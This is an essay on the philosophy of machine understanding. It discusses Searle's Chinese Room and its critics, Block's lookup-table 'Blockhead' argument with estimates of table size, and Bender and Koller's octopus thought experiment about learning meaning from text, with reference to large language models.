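Several critics conceded that a computer in a locked room could not know what "hamburger" means, but thought that a computer in a robot with cameras and arms might learn it as a child does. Searle noted that these critics were granting that understanding takes more than handling symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. He has more work to do, but he still doesn't understand the symbols.

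Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that even if a man sitting in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between the symbols and the world, another kind of link might work. This objection seems correct if externalism is true. Like Putnam's word "elm", the robot's symbol for hamburgers might get its reference from outside. It could refer to hamburgers because they regularly cause it, even if the man inside doesn't know what it means.

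But reference is not enough for understanding, as the girl who carried the message about isobars showed. The robot can also do some of the things with the word "hamburger" that she could not do with "isobar". It can fetch a hamburger when somebody asks for one and detect when the kitchen has sent a cheese sandwich instead. By the ordinary signs, the robot understands the word better than the room does. Searle would say that we are again judging by outward behaviour. The robot reply does not refute the claim that symbols without any connection to the world have no meaning of their own, and many of its supporters accept that claim.

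Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who largely defends Searle, turned the argument into a research problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the problem with his example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to further entries, so at some point the learner needs a symbol that connects with something outside the dictionary.

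### Water pipes and rainstorms

Another objection imagines a program that, instead of using a script about restaurants, copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story. If the speaker understands the story, the objection goes, the program must too. Searle first remarked that this was an odd thing for supporters of strong AI to say, since they had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He then imagined the man operating water pipes instead of handling symbols. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and each connection between pipes stands for a synapse in the speaker's brain. When he has worked all the right valves, the Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

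Searle argued that such a program copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to cause understanding, which he took to be as biological as the power to make milk. He compared it to a computer simulation of a rainstorm, which doesn't leave anyone drenched. He thought Martians with a different chemistry might also have this power, and so might a machine that we build, if it duplicated the brain's causal powers and not just its formal structure.

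Some simulations, however, are also the real thing. A simulated calculation gives a correct sum, and an artificial heart pumps real blood. Chalmers suggests that a simulation of something is a real instance of it if being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised. Rain also has to be wet, but perhaps understanding depends only on organisation. Searle's comparison with rain assumes that understanding requires something more.

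Another thought experiment challenges Searle's view. Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time. Surgeons replace each with an artificial one, which Searle operates by radio from his room, so the rest of the brain continues as before. Otto talks as he always did. If Searle is right, Otto must lose his understanding, suddenly or gradually, while still saying that he understands perfectly well. This consequence is strange but doesn't refute Searle, who argued that his opponents' views had many strange consequences too. He never said exactly which causal powers of the brain produce understanding. Until somebody does, we can't tell whether a silicon chip has them or whether the artificial neurons would preserve them.

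### How we know that other people understand

Some critics argued that we judge whether other people understand Chinese by what they say and do, so if a computer says and does the same, we should conclude that it understands too. Searle answered that his question was what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He said it can't be just computation and its results, because these can exist without understanding.

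This is a fair distinction between what understanding is and what counts as evidence of it, but apt answers to new questions can still be evidence. Smoke would be poor evidence of fire only if smoke machines were common, and apt answers would be poor evidence of understanding only if many things really gave them without understanding. Searle's room is an imaginary example of such a thing, and it is an example only if the whole system doesn't understand. When Searle wrote, only people could carry on an unrestricted conversation, so conversation was excellent evidence of understanding.

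Searle accepted that if a robot behaved like a person over a large range of situations, we would rightly suppose that it had a mind, but he thought we would stop supposing this as soon as we discovered a formal program inside it. With dogs, he thought, we rely both on their behaviour and on seeing that they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. But visitors from another planet would not have skin like ours, and we should not wait for a brain scan before deciding whether they understood our greeting.

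The argument also raises a puzzle about evolution. Natural selection works on what animals do, so if something that merely processes symbols could behave just like something that understands, understanding gave our ancestors no advantage, and it is unclear why it evolved. Understanding might simply be how brains came to produce the behaviour, just as blood is red although its colour brings no advantage, but that would make understanding less important than Searle wanted it to be.

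### Can we trust our reaction to the story?

Many of Searle's critics thought that he relied too much on intuition. Paul and Patricia Churchland imagined a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. According to James Clerk Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves, yet the room stays dark. This doesn't refute Maxwell, because the man's waves oscillate far too slowly for anyone to see. Similarly, a man who shuffles symbols by hand works so slowly that we may fail to recognise understanding when it is there.

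Dennett went further and said that speed is essential to intelligence, since a creature that thinks too slowly cannot look after itself. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, this would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. The Churchlands' comparison with light is better, but we know that light consists of waves because physicists have a well-tested theory of it. Nobody has a similar theory of understanding that would justify rejecting our reaction to the room.

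Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and knows what it is doing. None of them would understand English, and they would wrongly find it absurd that they could create somebody who does by squirting chemicals at one another. So a part of a system can be mistaken even when it finds it obvious that nothing around it understands. This shows that the man in the room is badly placed to judge whether the system understands, though it does not show that Searle was mistaken.

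### Understanding and consciousness

In his 1980 paper, Searle wrote about understanding and intentionality and hardly discussed consciousness. Thirty years later he wrote that the Chinese Room had shown that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". He had come to hold that a state can have original intentionality only if it is at least potentially conscious. On this view, a sleeping person still believes that snow is white because she could become aware of that belief on waking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this shift to consciousness.

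The force of the argument depends on whether understanding requires consciousness. Suppose first that it does not, and that understanding is only the grasp people show in what they can do with words and facts. The man in the room still does not understand Chinese, because he cannot tell us in English whether the customer ate the hamburger. But by the same standard the system does rather well. It concludes from the story that the customer left his hamburger uneaten, answers new questions, and admits a mistake when a Chinese speaker points one out. It fails at tasks that require eyes and hands. On this view Searle has shown only that someone can carry out a program without understanding what it does.

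If understanding does require consciousness, the system's good answers don't settle whether it understands, and we have to ask whether running a program could produce consciousness. The Chinese Room helps little with this question. The man has no experience of understanding Chinese, but supporters of the virtual mind reply never expected him to have another mind's experiences. That leaves the intuition that paper, rules and pencils could not be conscious, which Leibniz's mill had already prompted without involving language. Dennett similarly complained that Searle had confused the claim that syntax cannot produce semantics with the claim that it cannot produce consciousness of semantics.

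So the argument is convincing about the man on either view, but it is convincing about the whole system only if we also assume that understanding needs consciousness and that the system has none. Searle believed both and may have been right, but the story does not establish either.

There are reasons to distinguish understanding from conscious experience. Suppose you ask a woman for the sum of 5 and 7, and she says 12. Through some quirk, she consciously experienced hearing "10 and 14", but everything else in her worked as usual. It seems natural to say that she understood the question, although her experience didn't match it. People also sometimes feel that they understand something when they don't. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, the writer Andy Masley (2026) uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what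 it is like to be someone, and access consciousness, which is the availability of information to many parts of the mind at once. Masley argues that human understanding mostly depends on neither, and that where it does depend on consciousness, it depends only on access consciousness, which a machine could have without feeling anything.

Supporters of Searle can reply that this leaves out what we care about. Harnad holds that even a robot whose symbols connect with the world would lack the feeling of understanding. If that feeling is part of what "understand" means, no amount of good conversation will prove that it is there. But conversation can't prove that other people have the feeling either, and we can still tell which of our friends speak Chinese.

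### After Searle

Searle died on 17 September 2025, according to Kuhn's *John Searle (1932-2025)* (2025). He was 93. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) mentions that Berkeley had withdrawn his emeritus title over sexual harassment, then uses his argument to distinguish what computers do from human thought. Semafor's report of his death, *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025), summarised the argument as showing that AI could never be conscious. Many people now remember it this way, but in 1980 he wrote that an artificial machine could think if it had the right causal powers, and that a program alone would not give it those powers.

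In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese Room because it assumed a program that could converse like a person, which he called science fiction given the technology of the time. That objection no longer holds, because language models can now converse this way. Schank's team wrote their script by hand and its answers rarely surprised them, whereas language models produce a great deal of text that surprises the people who built them.

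The room is now a standard way to introduce the question of whether language models understand. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) uses it cautiously, to mark the limits of symbol manipulation and not to argue that machines could never match human intelligence. It adds that if genuine understanding ever arose in a machine, we could miss it, because it might be indistinguishable from the simulated kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* also presents the room, but a footnote calls Searle's version tendentious because it treats a language with more than a billion speakers as unintelligible. Searle said only that the writing was meaningless to him. The footnote is still useful, because the argument should not depend on which language is in the room. It works equally well for a reader in Shanghai who imagines a room full of Hungarian.

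The rule book contains knowledge of Chinese that the man using it lacks. The answers have their ordinary meaning in Chinese, whether or not anybody in the room means anything by them, and they respond to questions that nobody prepared for. The man understands no Chinese, and Searle's argument leaves open whether anything else in the room does.

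## A table that lists a reply to every conversation

Searle's rule book could give its user Chinese sentences that the book's writers had never thought of. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses just as well but never produces a new sentence. He was challenging the test that Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If a plainly unintelligent machine could pass, passing would not prove that a machine thinks.

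In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that even a very simple machine could pass the Turing test if it had a large enough table of stored replies. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) worked out the idea in detail.

### Aunt Bertha

Block's test lasts an hour. Nobody can type more than a certain number of letters in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though vast. A large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout. To make the remarks convincing, they imagine a definite person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has sat her down at a teletype and asked her to answer silly questions. They record the list on tape, and the machine uses it as follows:

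1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.

This continues until the hour is up. If the judge asks for nonsense, the machine may type nonsense, because that is a sensible reply. Questions about this week's news are harder, but the programmers could imitate someone who, like Robinson Crusoe, has heard no news for twenty-five years.

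Philosophers now usually call the machine "Blockhead". Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. A two-way radio also gives sensible replies, but they come from a person who hears the questions, whereas Block's programmers finished their work before the judge asked anything.

### Why the answers are not enough

Block was attacking the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. His machine has this capacity but no intelligence. So two systems could answer every possible question equally well even if only one was intelligent. Whether a system is intelligent must depend on how it produces its answers, a doctrine Block called "psychologism".

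He supported it with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. Then we find out that he is copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. His moves are as good as before, but we no longer think he is a genius.

Block argued that a computer's cleverness doesn't always belong to its programmers. If his machine makes a pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of that pun as a reply in that very conversation. But if the programmers had instead given the machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its puns would be its own, just as ours are our own even though our parents brought us up.

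The machine would be no more intelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, like the poem on the beach, with no programmers whose intelligence it could echo. Block concluded that it lacks intelligence because it only matches strings and copies out the next one. But he imagined Martians who write for our journals and make films that we enjoy, and said it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds work differently. He ruled out only one kind of process, and he admitted that he could not say much about what richer kind of process intelligence needs.

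A defender of the table might suppose that the programmers filled it in by running a complete model of Bertha's mind on every possible conversation. The table would then be a faster version of that model, so anyone who thinks the model has thoughts would need a reason to deny that the table does. But it seems more natural to say the thinking took place when the programmers ran the model. The table records the results, as a diary records its owner's past thoughts.

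### Counting the conversations

Suppose the judge and the machine know 20,000 words and exchange 1,000 words in all. Each of the 1,000 places can hold any of the 20,000 words, so there are at most 20,000¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. The base-10 logarithm of 20,000 is about 4.30103, so this number is about 10⁴³⁰¹.

Most of these strings are gibberish. To count only plausible English, we can use an estimate by Shannon, who had people guess the next letter of a text and concluded that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter. This means that each new letter is, on average, about as hard to predict as the toss of a coin. At five letters a word, 1,000 words carry 5,000 bits, which gives

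2⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵⁰⁵

conversations. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If every atom could store a whole conversation, we would still need 10¹⁴²⁵ universes. A table with one entry for each atom in ours could cover conversations of only about 53 words.

The programmers can save some space by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say, rather than every reply the machine could give. Block described a version like this, in which the conversations form a branching tree. If the judge types half of the 1,000 words, the tree has about 2²⁵⁰⁰ complete branches, or 10⁷⁵³, which is still far too many to store.

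Block knew that the table was too big to build. He supposed that there were 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's test might take a hundred of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. He replied that his machine need only be logically possible. One conceivable exception refutes the claim that intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly, even if nobody could build it. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, in which case the tapes could fit into something the size of a head.

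This is a good reply to a definition, but most people who take conversation seriously treat it as evidence, so it matters whether such a table could exist in our universe. In *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines*, Shieber (2014) asks how long a test a machine using one could pass under the laws of nature. Shieber had earlier based an estimate on the age of the universe, and now shows that the time needed for communication shortens the longest test the machine could pass. A larger table needs more resources and is also slower to use. An entry from the far side of a table as wide as the Milky Way would take about 100,000 years to arrive, even at the speed of light.

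### Ten billion chapters

Conversation is a difficult example because people disagree about which replies are sensible. Levesque chose his Summation Room, where the man has to add twenty ten-digit numbers, because nobody disagrees about sums. A book listing every total would be impossibly large, with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on down to twenty levels, for a total of (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. The man would turn to the chapter for the first number, then to the section for the second, continue down to the twentieth, and copy out the sum he found there.

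The user of the pamphlet has only a small table, but he consults it more often. He looks up three entries for each digit, so ten columns of twenty digits take 600 look-ups. If the numbers had twenty digits each, the pamphlet would take 1,200 look-ups and the book would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries.

A partial book would not help. In 2009 Levesque estimated that nobody could build anything that stores more than about 10²⁰ numbers. A book of that size would contain the answer for only one list in 10¹⁸⁰, so its user would almost always fail on a random list.

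Levesque also considers a mixture of storage and method, in which the man has a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers and uses it to add the twenty numbers one after another. He relies on a far bigger memory than the user of the pamphlet, but Levesque counts this as adding too. The man is working in base ten billion, with each ten-digit number as a single digit. We all rely on memory in this way, since we memorized that 8 × 7 is 56 instead of working it out. But if the man could only look up one pair and hand out the answer, he would not know how to add, because that procedure gives him no way to add a third number.

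### How fast the table grows

When the numbers get twice as long, the work with the pamphlet doubles, but the number of entries in the book is squared. Computer scientists say that the work or storage a problem needs grows polynomially if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and exponentially if each addition to the problem multiplies the amount needed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks philosophers should care about this difference.

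Aaronson draws only a limited conclusion from the table. People decide that somebody is conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, at most 10²⁰ bits by his generous estimate. A table of replies to every such exchange would be finite, so a computer could in principle consult it. Penrose, who argues that no computer could match human mathematicians, therefore cannot show that machines must fail the test by showing that some things are uncomputable. He would have to argue that any program that passes must be astronomically large or slow, which nobody has proved.

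Aaronson also discusses a reply that several critics have made to Searle. The critics argue that people readily agree a giant table would understand nothing, but no such table can exist. It is hard to explain how a compact, fast program could converse well unless it contains representations of abstract concepts and some capacity for learning and reasoning, which we expect to find in a mind. The difference between polynomial and exponential growth might then help distinguish things that think from things that don't. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position on it.

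He is more confident that efficiency matters to knowledge. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591, because it is 40² − 3². The same people may be unable to find the prime factors of 1,591, although the answer is the same fact. He suggests that knowing Spanish, or the rules of bridge, means having a method for answering a large range of questions in a reasonable time.

### The size of a language model

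We can compare the table with Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion public parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. At 5,000 bits a conversation, the same space could hold about 1.3 billion conversations of 1,000 words, or one in 10¹⁴⁹⁶ of the plausible ones.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that this model, when instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, passed a test in which judges compared it with a person. Judges took another model, GPT-4.5, for the human significantly more often than chance. Neither model passed reliably without such instructions.

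So a system small enough to exist that answers this widely must use method and not only storage:

1. The system gives apt replies in far more possible conversations than it has bits.
2. It therefore cannot store a separate reply for each conversation.
3. So it must work out many of its replies from material that it stores once and uses again and again.

This works only if the replies depend on the details of the conversation. A program that always answers "Tell me more" can reply in all 10¹⁵⁰⁵ conversations with almost no memory. Levesque gives the example of a speaker who says only "I love the Yankees!" and sounds exactly like a fanatical baseball fan.

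We can test only a tiny sample of conversations, so premise 1 also rests on an inference. The inference is safe for random lists of numbers, because a partial table would fail at once. But people often ask the same questions, and a model's training data may include them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 cannot give the answer to 13 × 12, but that it can be hard to know whether a test is new to a model this large. Long and unusually detailed conversations are therefore better evidence than stock questions.

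The argument also doesn't show how much a model memorises. A model may memorise a great deal and supplement that with crude rules. Training can also replace memorised answers with a general method. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network that first memorised answers in a kind of clock arithmetic, then learned a general way to calculate them and dropped the memorised ones.

### From method to understanding

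A pocket calculator uses a method but understands nothing, so using a method does not imply understanding. The harder question is whether a method good enough for unrestricted conversation could also work without understanding.

Block thought that it could. He imagined a computer that starts with the position and velocity of every particle in your body and calculates how your fingers would move on the keyboard in response to a question. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so longer conversations don't require vastly more memory. It would answer just as you would, but Block suggested that it would only be calculating trajectories to mimic your thinking. He admitted that his case for this was incomplete.

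People who are sure about the table may well be unsure about this computer. If you hesitate between Heraclitus and Plato before naming your favourite philosopher, something in the simulation corresponds to your hesitation, but the table contains only your final answer. Whether the simulation understands is much the same question as whether Searle's whole room does, and counting the table's entries does not answer it.

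Some of Block's opponents amended their definition of intelligence to the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion. Block answered that they had conceded his point, since the amendment is about what goes on inside the machine. He also thought the condition was hard to state. If a system only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over, a table with clever ways of saving memory might qualify. But if it must avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because our brains may only postpone it.

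The counting argument is more useful to someone who treats conversation as evidence of understanding. Block's table would produce apt replies without understanding, as a smoke machine produces smoke without fire, but we know that no such table exists. Apt replies to new questions are therefore better evidence of understanding than they would otherwise be. How much better depends on whether something else could produce them without understanding, such as a large stock of half-general rules that usually give the right result.

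### Intelligence per bit

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, which appeared in April 2026, Kang-Sin Choi turns the contrast between storage and method into a definition. The "intelligence density" of a system is

I = log₂ N / C,

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help you to describe the other more briefly. A system "memorises" if C has to grow along with the number of outputs. It "knows" a domain, such as multiplication, if C stays fixed while the number of outputs grows without limit.

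Choi estimates that long multiplication takes about 800 bits, including the table for single digits. There are 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, and log₂ 10²ⁿ is about 6.6n, so the density is about 6.6n/800. It rises with n, from 0.08 for ten-digit numbers to 8.3 for thousand-digit ones. A table of the products of all ten-digit numbers has a density of about 10⁻²⁰. Choi estimates a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ for Block's machine, even for conversations of only 100 words. Choi counts both language models and human brains as systems that know.

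No real system has unlimited outputs. Block had made a similar point about people, none of whom could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years. Choi treats unlimited output as an idealisation and says that in practice it is enough to test a system well beyond anything it could have stored.

A more serious problem is that the definition is very easy to satisfy. A program that types back whatever you type has a short description and gives a different output for every input, so its density rises without limit as the inputs get longer. By Choi's definition, it knows copying. Choi could accept this, because the definition makes correctness relative to a domain and copying is a domain. But then a system can know a domain in this sense without understanding anything.

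Choi does not claim otherwise. The paper reserves the word "understanding" for how a system acquires or changes its methods, and leaves the study of it to future work. In this sense, a man who follows Levesque's pamphlet knows how to add, but he would show understanding only if he could devise the pamphlet or repair a faulty one. This is narrower than the ordinary sense, but it does include correcting mistakes, and a table can never correct its own.

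Block's table, if it could exist, would contain whatever knowledge its programmers put into Bertha's replies, and its words would have their ordinary English meaning. It would have an answer to every question that could be asked within the hour, but only because somebody had prepared each one, and it would understand nothing.

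## An octopus that learns from overheard messages

Somebody who knew Chinese had to write Searle's rule book, and somebody had to think of each of Aunt Bertha's replies. Language models have no such authors, and the early ones acquired their rules by learning to predict text. This raises the question of how much anyone could learn about what words mean from words alone.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands. Earlier visitors left telegraphs connected by an underwater cable, which A and B use to message each other. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is extremely good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer each of A's messages. Then it gets lonely, cuts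 the cable and answers A in B's place.

O's replies are convincing while A chats about her day. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O sends that. A is satisfied because she assumes that whoever writes English sentences means something by them, as did the walker who found a poem on the beach. Later, an angry bear chases A, and she grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O has no useful answer, and A would notice this if she survived the attack.

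Bender and Koller gave A's request to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. One completion recommended punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. Another sensibly told her to hold the sticks over her head, but added that her heart would then stop. A current model would probably tell her to back away slowly and use the sticks to look bigger. But such a model has been trained on a great deal of text about bears, whereas O had only two people's small talk to learn from.

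### Form, meaning and intent

Bender and Koller call anything observable about language its form, whether it is ink, bytes or the movements of a speaker's tongue. People produce forms for a purpose, such as telling somebody something or getting a window opened, and this purpose is their communicative intent. Meaning is a relation between the two:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents. M contains every pair (e, i) in which people can use e to convey i. A listener understands an expression by working out i from e. To do this, she uses the expression's conventional meaning, or word meaning, and what she knows about the situation, as the guests had to do when their guide excused the late supper by talking about boiling water.

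The argument against O then goes roughly like this:

1. Meaning links expressions to something outside language.
2. A system that learns only from form receives the expressions but not what they are linked to.
3. Nobody can learn how two sets of things are linked by studying only one of them.
4. So a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller hold that the amount of text makes no difference, and that O could listen for as long as it liked.

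The third premise is the doubtful one. Popper's successors could decipher the logarithms from the pattern in the figures because they already knew about numbers. A single English sentence gives a learner no such help, but millions of sentences contain many patterns. So a learner can sometimes find the link from one side, if the text has enough structure and the learner has some acquaintance with its subject. O has no acquaintance with the ropes and coconuts that A writes about.

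Some texts also supply part of their own meaning. Bender and Koller imagine a system that reads every Java program on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never sees a program run. They thought it ridiculous to expect this system to work out what a program would do. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which record the result a program should give for a given input. Bender and Koller replied that a learner could use these only if its makers had equipped it to recognise them. But it isn't clear why the makers would have to help. A system that must predict what follows "add(2, 3) should equal" will do better once it has worked out what "add" does.

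Studies of children give the premise some support. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and toddlers learn a new word from an adult who is attending to the same object as they are, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. But other learners may not need what toddlers need, and language models learn from far more text than any toddler encounters.

### A dictionary in one language

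Bender and Koller built on what Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asked how a system's symbols could have a meaning for the system itself, rather than one that is "just parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, who is in the same position as O. A codebreaker who already speaks another language might make some progress, but *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) stresses that the hard case is learning Chinese as a first language. If the entry for "hot" is "the opposite of cold" and the entry for "cold" is "the opposite of hot", the learner can find out that they are opposites, but not which of them describes a boiling kettle.

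Harnad thought that only some words need a connection to the world. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a description that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then pick out the first zebra she sees. According to *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), the basic words almost certainly connect to the world through our ability to pick out, with our senses and movements, the things they stand for. The paper then examines how many words a learner must know in this way before the dictionary can supply the rest.

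The man in the Chinese Room has a perfect set of rules from the start, and Searle asks whether following them amounts to understanding. O and the dictionary learner have no rules, and the question is what they could find out. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) draws a similar contrast. Searle leaves us to explain how a whole system could understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not, while Harnad asks how a system could acquire meanings for its symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Searle's criticism covers both neural networks and programs with explicit symbols, while Harnad criticized only the symbolic programs and proposed combining them with neural networks to solve the problem.

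Unlike Searle's argument, the octopus argument also makes a prediction. Searle supposes that the room's answers are perfect, so no answer could count against him. Bender and Koller say that a system that learns only from form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They argue that to keep giving good answers without learning meaning, O would have to memorise infinitely many of them, because people always have new things to say. But Levesque's pamphlet gives correct sums that nobody has stored in it, because it contains a method for adding. O might find a method too, and its success would then depend on how good a method it could find in other people's messages.

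### What the words leave out

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, make part of the octopus argument exact. Let M be what a speaker means, U the words she uses, and C the context, which includes everything else that she and her listener share. Then

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The left side is the uncertainty about A's meaning for someone who has only the words. It equals the uncertainty for a listener who also has the context, plus the amount the context removes. Suppose that when A writes "It's back", she means the bear half the time and a pelican the other half, and that B can see her beach through a telescope. B then has no uncertainty, while O has one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss, all of it due to the missing context. Unless another message mentions the animal, O will be right half the time, however long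 it has been listening.

Cheng and Cotterell proved that this uncertainty limits how often any system can recover a speaker's meaning from her words. They tested the limit on about 905,000 short lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, and a fifth of the lines omitted one. The task was to say which of twelve pronouns the speaker meant. They estimated the limit at about 93 per cent. Copying the pronoun if there was one, and otherwise guessing "I", was right 85 per cent of the time. Predictions from the internal states of six language models, three of which had also learned from images, were hardly better.

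This limit applies to reading a single message, and people face it too. A Chinese viewer who saw one line of subtitles without the picture could not beat the ceiling either. So the result doesn't show that a system can't learn what "you" and "I" mean from a great deal of text. But it helps explain why O has such a hard time. A and B both know what a coconut is and never need to describe one. Somebody writing an encyclopedia or a children's book can't rely on what the reader has seen, and so puts more into words. The amount of text may not matter in principle, as Bender and Koller say, but the audience it was written for does.

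### Meaning as a place among other concepts

The best-known reply is that O may have learned quite a lot of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that we understand many terms that refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine", or to something no one could point at, such as "justice". Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't come from the stamps we have seen. A country might make stamps of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use smells. We would recognise all of these as stamps because their users pay for them and attach them to mail to get it delivered. On this account, a concept's meaning lies largely in its conceptual role, the way it connects with other concepts in a person's thinking.

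Piantadosi and Hill think that a learner can recover these connections from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon because gravity produces those movements. In the same way, a system that predicts text well may have to work out how paying, posting and delivering are related. They conclude that we can't tell what a model means from its training data and would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

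Some evidence suggests that models do learn such relations. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a small grid written out as text and a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north". The model then used other direction words correctly, even when the experimenters rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. It seems to have learned from text how directions are related and to have needed only a few examples to apply this to the grid. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites a related finding that researchers can map a language model's representations of words onto a vision model's representations of images well enough to retrieve the right visual concept.

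In the grid experiment, though, the examples came from people who could already tell left from right. The account is limited because a set of relations may fit more than one set of things. A map with no compass and no place names can be accurate but no help to a walker who can't match any point on it to the ground. Piantadosi and Hill accept part of this. They say O lacks some of the role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, just as people once didn't know the chemistry of water but still meant something by the word. They treat reference as one part of a concept's role that matters for some concepts and not for others.

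The bear emergency supports Bender and Koller's side better than it first seems. They say that helping A requires someone who can match words to real things. But O answers by telegraph, and A can see the sticks. She needs someone who knows that a long stick keeps an animal at a distance and that a sharp end works better than a blunt one. People write such things down, though not in the messages O overheard. They seldom write down how much a green branch bends before it snaps, or how hard you have to push, so an adviser who knew only books might well get this wrong.

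*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that a system that receives only linguistic forms does not thereby acquire a speaker's intentions or surroundings. But it objects to treating those forms as uninterpreted marks, because the language people write is a product of their dealings with the world. This explains why O has something to learn, but not how much it could learn.

### Colours and prime numbers

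People blind from birth know a lot about colour. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) mentions studies in which people born with limited vision understood and responded to colour words much as sighted people do. Someone who has never seen anything can learn from conversation that orange lies between red and yellow, and that tomatoes turn from green to red as they ripen. Like the person who learns about zebras, she connects new words to words she already knows.

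This refutes the idea that nobody can understand a word without having perceived what it stands for, but we can conclude less from it about O. A blind woman has held tomatoes, eaten them and asked other people about them. Her colour words rest on words she has learned through touch, taste and action, whereas none of O's words for things on land have such support. She still can't tell which of two shirts is red without help.

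The example of prime numbers is harder for Bender and Koller. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that can be divided exactly only by 1 and itself. Nobody has seen or touched one. If O learned arithmetic from the messages, it could find that 37 divides 1,591 and conclude that 1,591 is not prime, and it is hard to say what else it would have to do to know what "prime" means. Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the prompt "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six, ten and five. They argued that the problem was beyond any model that learns only to predict text. But GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only to predict text and described in the same year, could add two-digit numbers reliably.

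But most words, such as "coconut", lack the kind of definition that settles every case for "prime". A learner who knew everything that people have written about coconuts might still fail to recognize one. Children do first learn to count with fingers and apples, as Harnad's followers could also point out, but that doesn't show that a calculation is meaningless to anyone who learned another way.

### How people and models rate words

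Researchers were evenly divided about these arguments. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, a survey asked people who work on language processing whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some nontrivial sense". *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) reports that 51 per cent of the 480 respondents agreed and 49 per cent disagreed. "Nontrivial" is vague, so some people on opposite sides may have disagreed only about the word "understand".

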